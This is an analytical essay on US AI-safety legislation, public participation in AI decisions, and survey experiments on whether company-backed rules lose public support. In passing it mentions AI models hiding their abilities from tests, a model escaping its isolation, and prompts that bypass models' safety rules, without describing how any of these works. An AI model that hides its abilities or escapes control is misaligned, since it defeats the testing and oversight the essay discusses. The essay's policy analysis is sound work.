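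Dividing the power would reduce both dangers. The July version of FRONTIER let developers appeal to the courts and required a report to Congress each time the secretary issued an emergency order. If federal law sets only a minimum, states can also act when Washington doesn't. Republican-governed Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A separate draft that senators were negotiating in September would have given up this protection by combining a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

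### Anger and blunt measures

Angry voters may demand rules that punish AI companies without making anyone much safer. *Artificial Debates* argues that a professional political movement will exploit hostility to AI. It expects the movement's message to be "ban it", because a simple message beats a careful one. In the British survey, two groups that were overwhelmingly worried about AI made up 45% of the population. The most AI-friendly group was split almost evenly between excitement and concern, so few people would campaign for AI. The essay adds that nobody has given the public a good answer to why companies are building AI if they think it might kill everyone.

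Sanders's bill largely fits this prediction. Its broad definition could cover useful systems that pose little danger of catastrophe, and litigation over them would not help anyone detect a model that was hiding its abilities. But a blunt rule gives companies fewer details to lobby over than a careful one, and inspectors can check a building site more easily than they can judge a safety case. A drastic proposal can also be a bargaining position, since the data centre moratorium would end once Congress passed a safety law.

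Public anger has also produced more careful proposals. The SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts provide for testing and blocking the most advanced models, but none would ban AI outright. In *What They're Saying*, Trahan's office recorded praise for the July version of FRONTIER from safety groups and from the Alliance for a Better Future, which supports AI development. Nobody can yet tell whether such a bill would pass or satisfy voters.

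### When the rules start to cost something

People who share an enemy may stop cooperating once a policy requires them to give up something they want. Left populists want the public to share the gains from AI, but halting advanced development would reduce those gains. Right populists may tolerate a slowdown until China seems to be catching up.

The coalition is already divided over money. Anthropic gave $40 million to a pro-safety political group, while Guardrails Alliance, a left-populist group, wants "to make AI money politically toxic", according to Gage. If Guardrails Alliance succeeds, it could hurt some candidates who support strict safety rules.

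The legislators backing AI safety proposals have also been a less varied group than the people who signed the *Statement*. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. In December, Maloy was still the only Republican formally supporting any of the three main proposals.

Supporters can answer that a coalition doesn't have to agree on its reasons or stay together for long. It needs a majority once to pass a law, and opponents then need a majority to repeal it. America's prohibition of alcohol lasted thirteen years even though many people liked drinking, but it was a constitutional amendment, which made it harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

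An AI regulator would be easier to weaken because it would need money and skilled staff every year, and Congress could cut both without repealing any law. If the regulator had to step in to block a model, a staff shortage would let dangerous models through. If new models needed a licence, as under MONITOR, the same shortage would delay them unless the law set a deadline for decisions. Companies facing those delays would have good reason to lobby for a larger budget for their regulator.

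## The case for giving the public a direct say

Even a well-funded regulator would have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a new AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster but would probably speed up cancer research. Engineers can try to refine that estimate, but they aren't trained to judge whether the research is worth the risk. Supporters of direct public participation see this as a choice about values, and they want ordinary citizens to help make it because everyone has to live with the result.

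Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is a prominent supporter of this view. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it burdens outsiders, when those outsiders can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, people couldn't opt out of the effects the way they can switch chatbots when they dislike one's tone.

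"Democratizing AI" often means giving more people access to it, but an essay from New Global Politics argues that democracy also needs a fair and equal way of making collective decisions. Someone with a free ChatGPT account, for example, has access to AI but no say over what OpenAI trains next.

### Why elections may not settle it

An election gives each voter one choice between candidates who differ on many issues, so the result rarely shows what voters think about any one issue. A Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026 came unusually close to a vote on AI safety. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Fortune (2026) reports that pro-safety groups, including one that Anthropic backed, spent $19 million supporting him. Leading the Future, a super PAC with ties to OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $8 million against him. Micah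 Lasher won and told the companies he would not take his "cues from either of you".

Lasher's victory suggests that AI companies can't simply buy a seat. But it is very weak evidence of how much AI risk people in Manhattan would accept, since a vote for Lasher wasn't necessarily a vote against the RAISE Act.

Lobbying can also block policies that most people support. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, compares AI with guns. Background checks for gun buyers have close to 90% support in both parties, yet Congress rarely acts, and people usually blame the gun lobby. Politicians can ignore a majority more safely when few of its members base their vote on the issue.

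AI may be such an issue. In September Bores launched Who Decides, a non-profit group that had commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about.

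The poll is reasonable evidence that people want a say, but weak evidence that they want to take part directly. A group that campaigns for this view paid for the poll, and billionaires are an unpopular alternative. "The public should decide" could also mean that Congress should decide. Bores himself is using ordinary politics, working through organisations in 11 battleground states before the 2028 election. A pollster could test whether people want something new by asking them to choose between Congress, an expert agency, a referendum and a panel of citizens.

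Ovadya and colleagues think government action is crucial but not enough, because companies know more about their models and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and politicians may want to entrench their own power. They therefore want citizens to help make decisions inside companies as well as in government. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that designs ways for the public to steer technology, describes a trilemma in which societies seem to have to sacrifice progress, safety or participation. It hopes better methods of collective decision-making can let societies keep all three.

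### Why a lottery and not a poll

Most of these proposals rely on mini-publics. A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lottery to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Ovadya and colleagues describe an imaginary British one on the risks of AI persuasion. A lottery picks 100 people who roughly match the country in age, gender, education, region and home ownership. Over six full days and four evenings, they hear from experts and interest groups and discuss the issue with the help of independent facilitators. They then agree on recommendations, and the government has promised to respond in public.

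A poll measures what people think before they have had much reason to study the subject. Members of a mini-public can ask what a question means, learn the drawbacks of each option and change their minds. They also have to explain their views to people who disagree.

A mini-public is much smaller than most polls, though. With only 100 members, chance alone can easily shift the result by several percentage points, so a large majority is more convincing than a 55–45 vote, which might have gone the other way with a different random selection of members.

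Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, also prefers lotteries to elections. In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, she argues that elections favour people with unusual ambition, money or charisma, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of holding power. Her earlier book *Democratic Reason* argues that a group's variety of perspectives can matter more than the ability of its individual members, because people who think differently can catch each other's mistakes. This advantage shrinks if all the members of a panel learn about AI from the same few experts, because they may then share those experts' mistakes.

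The Collective Intelligence Project also works with larger groups online, where people can vote on each other's statements. This reaches more people but gives them less time to learn and argue.

### From being informed to deciding

Companies can invite the public to take part without giving up any power. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens get. She was writing about city planning, but her eight rungs apply just as well to setting an AI company's safety threshold. The examples in this table are invented.

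| Rung | Arnstein's category | Example for an AI safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the body that sets the threshold |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold most of the votes on the threshold |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The company and a citizens' panel must agree on it |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two citizens join a committee that can outvote them |
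| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The company asks for opinions, then decides alone |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The company publishes the threshold and explains it |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The company holds meetings to calm people's fears |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | The company advertises the support of citizens it picked itself |

Citizens begin to share control at rung 6, where they can stop the company from doing what it wants. Anthropic's published risk reports belong on rung 3, however candid they are.

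A method's name doesn't show how much power it gives the public. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) classes citizens' juries as citizen power and surveys as non-participation. But a jury is just a consultation if the company can ignore its verdict, and a survey would give people real power if its result automatically became the rule.

Ovadya and colleagues use their own scale to measure how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to the public. At level 0, the company or government decides alone. At level 1, citizens give advice. At level 2, they write a complete rule, which takes effect unless the company or government vetoes or amends it through a procedure set in advance. At level 3, the rule is binding. At level 4, a specified event, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process. At level 5, democratic bodies also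 decide when and how to hold these processes.

Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts but only level 1 when it advises on wider policy. Its members don't represent the public at any level, which shows that a body can have real power over a company without being democratic. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving a badly designed panel too much power, because that could bind a company to a poor decision.

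### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, arguing that these decisions do not need this kind of democratic approval. In his view, AI has no pervasive effect by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has the relevant power. For example, a welfare office that uses an algorithm to detect fraud already needed legitimacy before it bought the algorithm.

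In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply that search engines and social networks have their influence only because of their algorithms. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives without being accountable to them. This reply is even stronger for catastrophic risk, since no public institution gave AI companies the power to decide how much risk the world should bear. Evidence cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what kinds of power need public authorisation.

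Himmelreich also thinks that wider participation would duplicate existing governance. This is more true of the European Union, which has a binding AI Act, than of the United States. Researchers could largely settle this point by checking whether a public body already makes the decision in question.

Participation takes time and money, and Himmelreich argues that this makes it unjust because the most marginalised people lack both. People with free time and good connections would dominate. A lottery helps, because organisers can seek out people who would never volunteer, and Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying them. Paying all 100 members of the imaginary British assembly for 60 hours each, at an invented rate of $25 an hour, would cost $150,000. Experts, facilitators and travel would add a good deal, but outside groups spent more than $40 million on the Manhattan primary. Some people will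 still be too ill or too busy to attend, and organisers can measure this problem by recording who declines.

Himmelreich also calls democratization "morally myopic", meaning it creates moral blind spots. For instance, a panel might spend days on killer robots and overlook a mundane fault in benefits software that leaves thousands of people without money. Good briefings reduce this danger, though experts have blind spots too. Researchers could test the objection by comparing the problems a panel identifies with those that specialists and affected people identify separately.

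His last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. Someone who loses a job because of a biased algorithm may need compensation more than a seat on a panel. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that being heard matters even when it doesn't improve the outcome. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Four-fifths of the groups changed nothing, yet having the chance made people see the process as fairer. But Wielinga and Buijsman admit that this may be because people discovered that the division was already as good as it could be. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who took no part in the discussion would see the process as fairer, and almost everyone would be in that position if 100 citizens decided for a country.

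Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so he is not against democratic control of AI and is close to supporters of binding public rules. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend participation and call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, but they accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks.

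### Participation as decoration

A company that has already made a decision could use a citizens' panel to make it look democratic. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Participation is work when a company trains a model on people's data without consent or pay. A one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide how to build a model, or whether to build it.

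Companies have before now benefited from participation without sharing power. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies involved office workers in designing new technology in the 1970s and 1980s. This improved the products, but it was "very unlikely to empower" the workers.

Groves and colleagues found similar concerns inside AI companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people who worked at such companies and three outside experts. One employee remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Interviewees mentioned consultation more than any other method, but companies generally consulted outside specialists rather than the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies' efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide.

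Several things held companies back:

- Participation was expensive, and many staff lacked the skills to run it.
- Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and the company did not reward those who tried.
- Staff worried about exploiting participants, especially those from marginalised groups.
- Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, and some of it might help competitors.
- People found it hard to discuss a general-purpose model that could be used for almost anything.

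Twelve interviews are a small sample, but most of the interviewees were already interested in participation. If even they had seen little of it, their colleagues had probably seen less. The interviews are also nearly four years old, and several leading companies have since run participation exercises. New interviews could show whether the same obstacles remain.

Ovadya and colleagues respond to the charge that public participation is decorative by arguing that clear levels make exaggeration easier to spot, as when a company operating at level 1 boasts of democratic oversight. They also argue that sharing power harms a company less than losing public trust or facing forced regulation. One of Groves's interviewees doubted that public pressure had such effects, saying that five years of bad headlines "didn't affect share price, or revenue". Ovadya and colleagues' checklist for decision-makers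 also includes the chance of "decreased criticism or consequences", much the same benefit that Sloane and colleagues fear companies are seeking.

A better safeguard is a law that requires participation and specifies what happens to the result. Two of Groves's interviewees pointed to the American approval process for medical devices, which they said requires patient involvement. Most interviewees favoured some regulation, though one expected companies to look for ways around it. Researchers could largely settle whether a particular exercise is just for show by comparing the panel's recommendations with what the company did, paying most attention to recommendations that would have cost it money.

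### Whether lay people can judge technical risk

Few members of the public could tell whether a safety test is sound or whether an AI system is hiding its abilities. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions, just as patients would not want an untrained person to diagnose them. They want citizens to decide questions of value, and note that citizens' assemblies have already handled problems of similar complexity with experts' help.

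A panel could, for example, decide how large a chance of disaster is tolerable, and specialists could then judge whether a model's risk stays below that limit. The panel could also decide in advance when staff must halt a model, though it would be useless at halting one that has just escaped its isolation.

This division of labour is harder to maintain for catastrophic risk, because experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. Suppose a panel accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, and one respected scientist puts a model's risk at 1 in a million while another puts it at 1 in 20. The panel would have to decide whom to believe, or what to do when nobody knows. Juries face a similar problem when expert witnesses contradict each other, but courts have established rules for choosing and questioning witnesses.

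Many of the best-informed witnesses on AI would also come from the companies that the public distrusts. Researchers could test how much this matters by asking two panels the same question, with company scientists briefing one and their critics briefing the other. There would be less reason to worry about lay judgement if both panels chose similar thresholds. If the thresholds were very different, whoever picked the experts would have made much of the decision.

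## Whether a safety measure loses support when companies are behind it

A voter who likes a bill requiring outside safety tests may later learn that OpenAI helped write it. She might suspect that OpenAI wants the tests because they will hurt its rivals. She might like the bill less, or conclude that a company had no right to write the law and that nobody should have to obey it.

Any of these reactions can happen without the others. Many drivers think carmakers advertise airbags to make money, but still want airbags. Most people also accept laws they dislike, including at least one tax. Cynicism about who proposed a safety rule threatens the rule much less than people's refusal to accept it.

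### Doubts about the companies' motives

The most direct evidence on motives comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by Verasight, an American polling firm. The firm told 1,690 adults that "AI companies have proposed regulations for the AI industry" and asked which statement best reflected their view of these proposals.

| View of the companies' proposals | All adults | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
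| Primarily designed to benefit the companies | 43% | 53% |
| Equally motivated by public interest and self-interest | 15% | 12% |
| Primarily designed to protect the public | 9% | 10% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% | 24% |

According to the answer choices, protecting the public meant that the companies "are genuinely trying to prevent harm from AI", while benefiting the companies meant "shaping regulations in ways that favor established players and block competition". The second answer is close to David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic. No answer exactly fitted people who think AI companies propose weak rules to avoid strict ones, though many of them probably chose the second. The question didn't name a specific proposal, such as California's SB 53, so the 43% were judging the companies in general.

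Anthropic was in a public dispute with the government at the time. On 12 June, six days before the survey began, the Trump administration imposed export controls on the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials were worried about prompts that bypass the models' safety rules, while Anthropic called the problem minor. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

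Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Some of them were probably siding with Trump rather than judging Anthropic's tests. The dispute may also have affected answers to the question about motives, although that question came earlier in the survey and mentioned neither side.

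Most people who were suspicious of the companies' motives still wanted a safety rule. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of the same respondents supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 11% opposed it. Even if all of those opponents were among the 43% who thought the companies' proposals self-serving, the remaining 32% of the sample, or about 74% of the sceptics, supported publication.

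Verasight did not tell respondents that any AI company supported such rules. Anthropic had endorsed the disclosure rules in SB 53, and some sceptics might have changed their minds if they had known. The survey shows that people can distrust the companies' proposals in general and still support a rule much like one a company backed.

### Company-led or government-led standards

In the same month, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters who should lead on safety standards, and 62% chose the government while 24% chose the companies. The institute campaigns for regulation, although its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes its work as independent research. It published its questions in full in *AI Toplines* (2026), and three of them asked people to choose between relying on the companies and giving the government more control.

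| Option that relies on companies | Share | Option with more government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies set standards and judge whether they meet them | 24% | Government sets standards and judges whether companies meet them | 62% |
| Companies choose whether to submit models for government tests | 22% | Government review is compulsory before release | 65% |
| Companies test their own models and government steps in mainly after problems | 20% | Government formally reviews models before wide release | 68% |

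Majorities of both parties chose government-led standards, with 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour.

The question on standards was fairly balanced in opening with the companies' best argument, that they "understand the technology best". But it combined writing the standards with enforcing them, so someone who would let OpenAI's engineers write a test, but would not let OpenAI judge its own results, had to choose the government. It also described the government's standards as "clear" and used no adjective for the companies' standards. A fairer question would separate writing standards from enforcing them, because many real proposals do. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, independent organisations would test the models.

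### How much the rule-maker matters

Unlike a choice between companies and government, a conjoint experiment can show how much people care about who writes a rule compared with what the rule is for, because they choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US.

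Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three on the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- The regulation would apply at either the national or the international level.

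People picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The introduction described the company option as "private self-regulation".

A participant might have to choose between a national safety rule proposed by technology firms and an international innovation rule proposed by governments. Someone who chose the first could have liked its purpose, its national scope or who proposed it, so a single choice reveals very little. But the experiment collected judgements of 256,302 proposals, and the features varied independently enough that, when estimating the effect of one, the influence of the others averages out.

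Lundgren and Tallberg report their results as marginal means. The marginal mean for safety is how often people chose proposals with a safety purpose, whatever their other features. It would be 50% if purpose made no difference, because people had to choose one proposal from each pair. They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. They chose proposals from governments just over 51% of the time and those from technology firms just under 49%, a gap of 2.9 points, or about a quarter of the gap between safety and innovation.

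Marginal means make preferences look weaker than they are in a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. One safety proposal then had to beat another, so those pairs always produce a result of 50%. The other 57% of pairs must account for the whole difference:

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × (share won against innovation) = 56.3%

The missing share is about 61%. The same calculation for who develops the rule gives governments about 52.5%, so a government proposal would beat a company one in about 21 of 40 contests.

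A proposal's purpose can easily matter more to people than who makes it. Based on the published estimates, people would choose a safety proposal from technology firms about 55% of the time, and an innovation proposal from governments about 45%. Ratings also differed little by source, averaging roughly 4.7 out of 7 for government proposals and 4.6 for company proposals, both above the neutral midpoint of 4. Company control reduced support for safety proposals by only about one percentage point more than for innovation proposals, a difference that could be due to chance.

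Even the small preference for government may depend on how long people have thought about the question. Compared with the first topic people saw, the preference was four points stronger in the second and about three points stronger in the third. Since it averaged 2.9 points, it must have been only about half a point in the first. People may have needed practice with the task, or repeated comparisons may have drawn their attention to who was in charge.

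These results seem to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's. Among its respondents who picked a side, 72% preferred government-led standards, but in the American part of the experiment people would choose governments in only about 52 or 53 of 100 comparisons. The two surveys were six months apart, and "technology firms" is a broader term than "AI companies". The bigger difference is probably that the institute gave reasons for each option and stated that companies would judge themselves, while people in the experiment saw two words in a grid alongside two other features.

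Both results can be right. Americans clearly prefer the government when asked who should set standards, but that preference matters little when proposals also differ in their aims. A real bill has many features, like the proposals in the experiment, but an advertisement attacking it as "the law Big Tech wrote" would draw voters' attention to who was behind it, much as the poll did.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that there is a "systematic misalignment" between dominant approaches to regulation and what citizens want. The least popular combination in their experiment was national self-regulation by companies to promote innovation, which they consider close to current US policy. The most popular was international regulation by governments to promote safety. The estimated gap between the two is about 18 points, and the choice of safety over innovation accounts for more than 12 of them. The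 results are therefore much stronger evidence that people want safety put first than that they reject rules written by companies.

### Where people object least to company control

The preference for government is far from universal. The table gives the change in how often people chose a proposal, in percentage points.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of technology firms |
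|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | +1.6 (not significant) |
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | +10.5 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 |

China has a large effect on the overall figure. The average for the other six countries is only about 1.6 points. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to say they prefer a private company to their government, even in an anonymous survey.

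Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Low trust in government probably matters too. In most of the seven countries, people trusted technology companies more than their government, by an especially wide margin in India and South Africa.

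Government's advantage also varied with the subject of the rule. It was 4.6 points on policing and 3.4 on warfare, but only 0.6 on the workplace, which could easily be chance. Employers already run workplaces, so rules from companies may seem less strange there. In Brazil and South Africa, the workplace was the only subject on which people slightly preferred companies.

The experiment's three subjects did not include catastrophic risk. Someone who would let technology firms write rules on office software might object strongly to those firms deciding how to test a model that could help make a biological weapon. But specialist knowledge seems more necessary for such tests, which could make company rules more acceptable. Researchers could find out by adding catastrophic risk to the experiment as a fourth subject.

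People who trusted technology companies less had a stronger preference for government. Even those with high trust in the companies slightly preferred government, so distrust doesn't fully explain the preference. People who distrusted the companies also tended to distrust government (the correlation between trust in the two was 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Someone who trusts neither has little reason to prefer one over the other, which may be why the average preference was so small in a country like the United States.

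Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 elite respondents, defined as people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. Government's advantage over companies was 8.6 points larger among the elite, while safety's advantage over innovation was 8.5 points smaller. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI also had a stronger preference for government than those who didn't.

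The elite respondents would include people such as doctors and bank managers, so they are mostly not technology elites. Still, the result does not fit the idea that objections to company control come mainly from ordinary people who resent elites. Some of the difference between elite and other respondents may reflect country rather than class. Degrees and high incomes were more common in the Chinese and Indian samples than in the other five, and Chinese respondents as a whole strongly supported government but showed little preference for safety. Repeating the comparison within each country would show how much of the difference remains.

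### When voluntary promises weaken demand for a law

Companies can also influence regulation by acting before the government does. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action reduces demand for strict laws. They ran experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often ask for such laws.

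In a plastic packaging example from Malhotra (2019), participants first rated their support for strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary promise companies could make to use recycled content in plastic containers. The promise was either demanding (70% recycled content) or modest (30%), and either all companies or only half would join. Participants then rated their support for the strict measures again.

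Modest promises reduced demand for strict laws in all three groups, especially when every company joined. Malhotra and his colleagues then ran a political simulation, in which supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases without voluntary action, 16% when all companies made a modest promise, and 4% when all made a demanding one. An industry could therefore get about four-fifths of the benefit of a demanding promise from a modest one, provided that every company made it.

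If AI works the same way, the accord that Trump signed with six company heads in September 2026 could reduce demand for a law, because it is voluntary and covers several of the largest companies. Voters would also find it harder to tell a demanding promise from a modest one. They can easily see that 70% recycled plastic is more than 30%, but few could rank two plans for testing whether a model hides its abilities.

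Distrust could also make the AI case different. The participants read what the companies would do and had little reason to doubt it, but voters have to decide whether to believe an AI company, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause. People who expect companies to break their promises should be harder to satisfy with a voluntary scheme, so distrust would weaken a company's own safety policy but help keep up demand for binding law.

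Polls are only weak evidence of which effect is stronger. In Navigator Research's surveys, demand for more AI regulation was a little higher in October, after the accord, than the previous December. The accord evidently didn't eliminate that demand, but demand might have risen further without it. A better test would be to tell some voters, chosen at random, about the accord and then ask all the voters whether Congress should pass a law. Another group could read about both the accord and a company's broken promise, which would show whether distrust cancels the accord's effect.

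*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) analyses the same problem with a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay might be tolerable for packaging, since a country can ban plastic containers a few years late, but it would matter much more if the law were meant to prevent a catastrophe that could happen in the meantime.

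### Changing the name on a proposal

A pollster can measure the effect of an endorsement by describing the same proposal to everyone but changing the name attached to it. Verasight did this in its June survey, using a politician rather than a company. The survey described a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random half of respondents read that Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the others read only that "a Senator" had.

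| Support for the stock transfer | "A Senator" | Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Under 30 | 81% | 69% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Participants were randomly assigned a version, so Sanders's name is the only systematic difference between the two groups. But each group had only about 850 people, and the five-point gap is just small enough to be due to chance. The larger drop among Republicans makes sense, since most of them dislike Sanders's politics, though it is based on fewer people. Many people judged the plan separately from Sanders, since nearly half of Republicans still supported it with his name attached.

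An AI company's name could affect support for a policy differently from Sanders's name. People mostly know where Sanders stands and can use his name as a clue about whether a policy suits them. A company's support for a rule that restricts it is harder to interpret. Some voters may think the rule must be weak, while others may think the danger must be serious if even OpenAI wants limits. The first reaction would lower support and the second would raise it, so an average effect close to zero could be the result of two strong, opposing reactions.

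In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, technology firms develop the rules, so it doesn't show whether a measure loses support when a company only endorses it, as Anthropic did with SB 53. An endorsement probably reduces support less than writing the rules would, because the government still makes the decision. But if the endorsement convinces people that the company secretly wrote the law, the loss of support could be just as large.

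The same method could test warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about extinction did not vary who gave the warning. A new experiment could attribute an identical statement about loss of control to Dario Amodei, to a university scientist with no company funding, to a former employee or to nobody. Participants would say how likely they think the danger is and whether they want a law. Both questions are needed because a person might believe Amodei about the danger and still distrust the law he recommends.

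All of this survey evidence predates autumn 2026, when several company leaders called for a slowdown. Those calls may have changed what people infer when a company supports strict rules.

### Refusing to accept a rule

Of these surveys, Verasight's comes closest to measuring whether people accept an authority's right to decide. Verasight asked, in general terms, who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine per cent thought the government should, "even if AI companies disagree", 15% thought the companies should because they understand the technology better, and 35% weren't sure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were almost equally likely to choose the government.

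Only 30% of people trusted the government to judge Anthropic's model, but a larger share gave it the final say. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the question about trust gave anyone who hadn't followed the news an easy way to avoid giving an opinion. Still, we would expect this difference if some people accept the government's authority without much confidence in its technical judgement.

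Even this question doesn't measure acceptance, because it is about who should win a dispute, not whether people would put up with a decision they thought was wrong. A Republican who wants the government to overrule Anthropic under Trump might feel differently if a Democratic president overruled xAI. The support ratings in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment don't measure acceptance either, since someone can rate a company's proposal at 3 out of 7 and still think everyone should follow it once it is in force.

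An experiment could measure suspicion, support and acceptance together. Every participant would read about the same safety test for advanced models, in one of four versions:

- Congress wrote the rule and passed it without any company's support.
- Congress wrote the rule, and OpenAI endorsed it before it passed.
- OpenAI wrote the rule, and Congress passed it unchanged.
- OpenAI adopted the rule as its own policy, without any law.

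Participants would say whom they think the rule is meant to benefit and how much they support it. They would then imagine that the rule delays a product they want, and say whether OpenAI should still have to follow it and whether the next government should repeal it. If participants were more suspicious of the second version than the first but no less willing to accept it, companies could endorse safety laws without much harm to those laws. If participants were also less willing to accept it, a company that wanted a law to last might do better not to endorse it.

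Such a survey would need about 1,500 people for each version, or 6,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in support. Detecting an effect as small as the 2.8 points that Lundgren and Tallberg found in the United States would take more than 4,000 people for each version, unless every participant judged several proposals.

It would also need to include people the rules would bind, such as programmers who work with open-weight models, because a sample of ordinary adults would contain very few of them.

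## Whether distrust of companies goes with concern about AI risk

Most people who doubt AI companies' motives still want safety rules. It is less clear whether they also worry more about catastrophe than other people do, because there are good reasons to expect either answer.

Distrust of AI companies could make people more or less worried about AI risk. Someone who thinks OpenAI would skip a safety test to beat a competitor has an extra reason to fear its next model. But some of the best-known warnings of catastrophe come from company leaders, and someone who thinks these leaders exaggerate to impress investors might dismiss the warnings as marketing.

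If the first prediction is right, people who trust the companies less should see more risk from AI. If the second is right, they should see less risk of catastrophe, though they might still worry about jobs or fake videos. Some people could react the first way and others the second, and a survey would then show only which reaction was stronger overall.

### Why distrust might raise concern

The psychologist Paul Slovic helped develop a way to study why some dangers frighten people more than others. People rate how risky hazards are and how strictly they want them regulated. As *Exploring the Determinants of Perceived Risk of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS)* explains, researchers then compare these ratings with people's other judgements, such as whether exposure is voluntary, how much dread the hazard provokes and whether anyone can control it. An AI catastrophe should rate badly on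 all three, since it could kill people who never chose the risk and had no way to reduce it.

Trust matters most when somebody else controls the danger. An airline passenger has to rely on the pilot, the mechanics and the regulator, whereas a rock climber relies mainly on her own skill. When other people control the risk, trust makes it tolerable to depend on them, according to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*. Almost everyone depends on others in this way to control the risks of advanced AI.

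According to *College Students' Experience of a Food Safety Class*, the risk-perception researcher Michael Siegrist found that people with more trust in the institutions behind gene technology saw less risk and more benefit in it. In 2000 he and George Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities went with lower perceived risk only for hazards the students felt they knew little about. This makes sense because people who understand a danger can judge it for themselves.

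But the result may not hold. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards and got contradictory results. Further analyses, not fully planned in advance, suggested that people rely on trust when they have less personal control over a danger than they want. In studies of COVID-19, meat and climate change, some of the same researchers had found a similar pattern for trust in authorities, but not for trust in industry. Research on trust in governments may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of distrusting AI companies.

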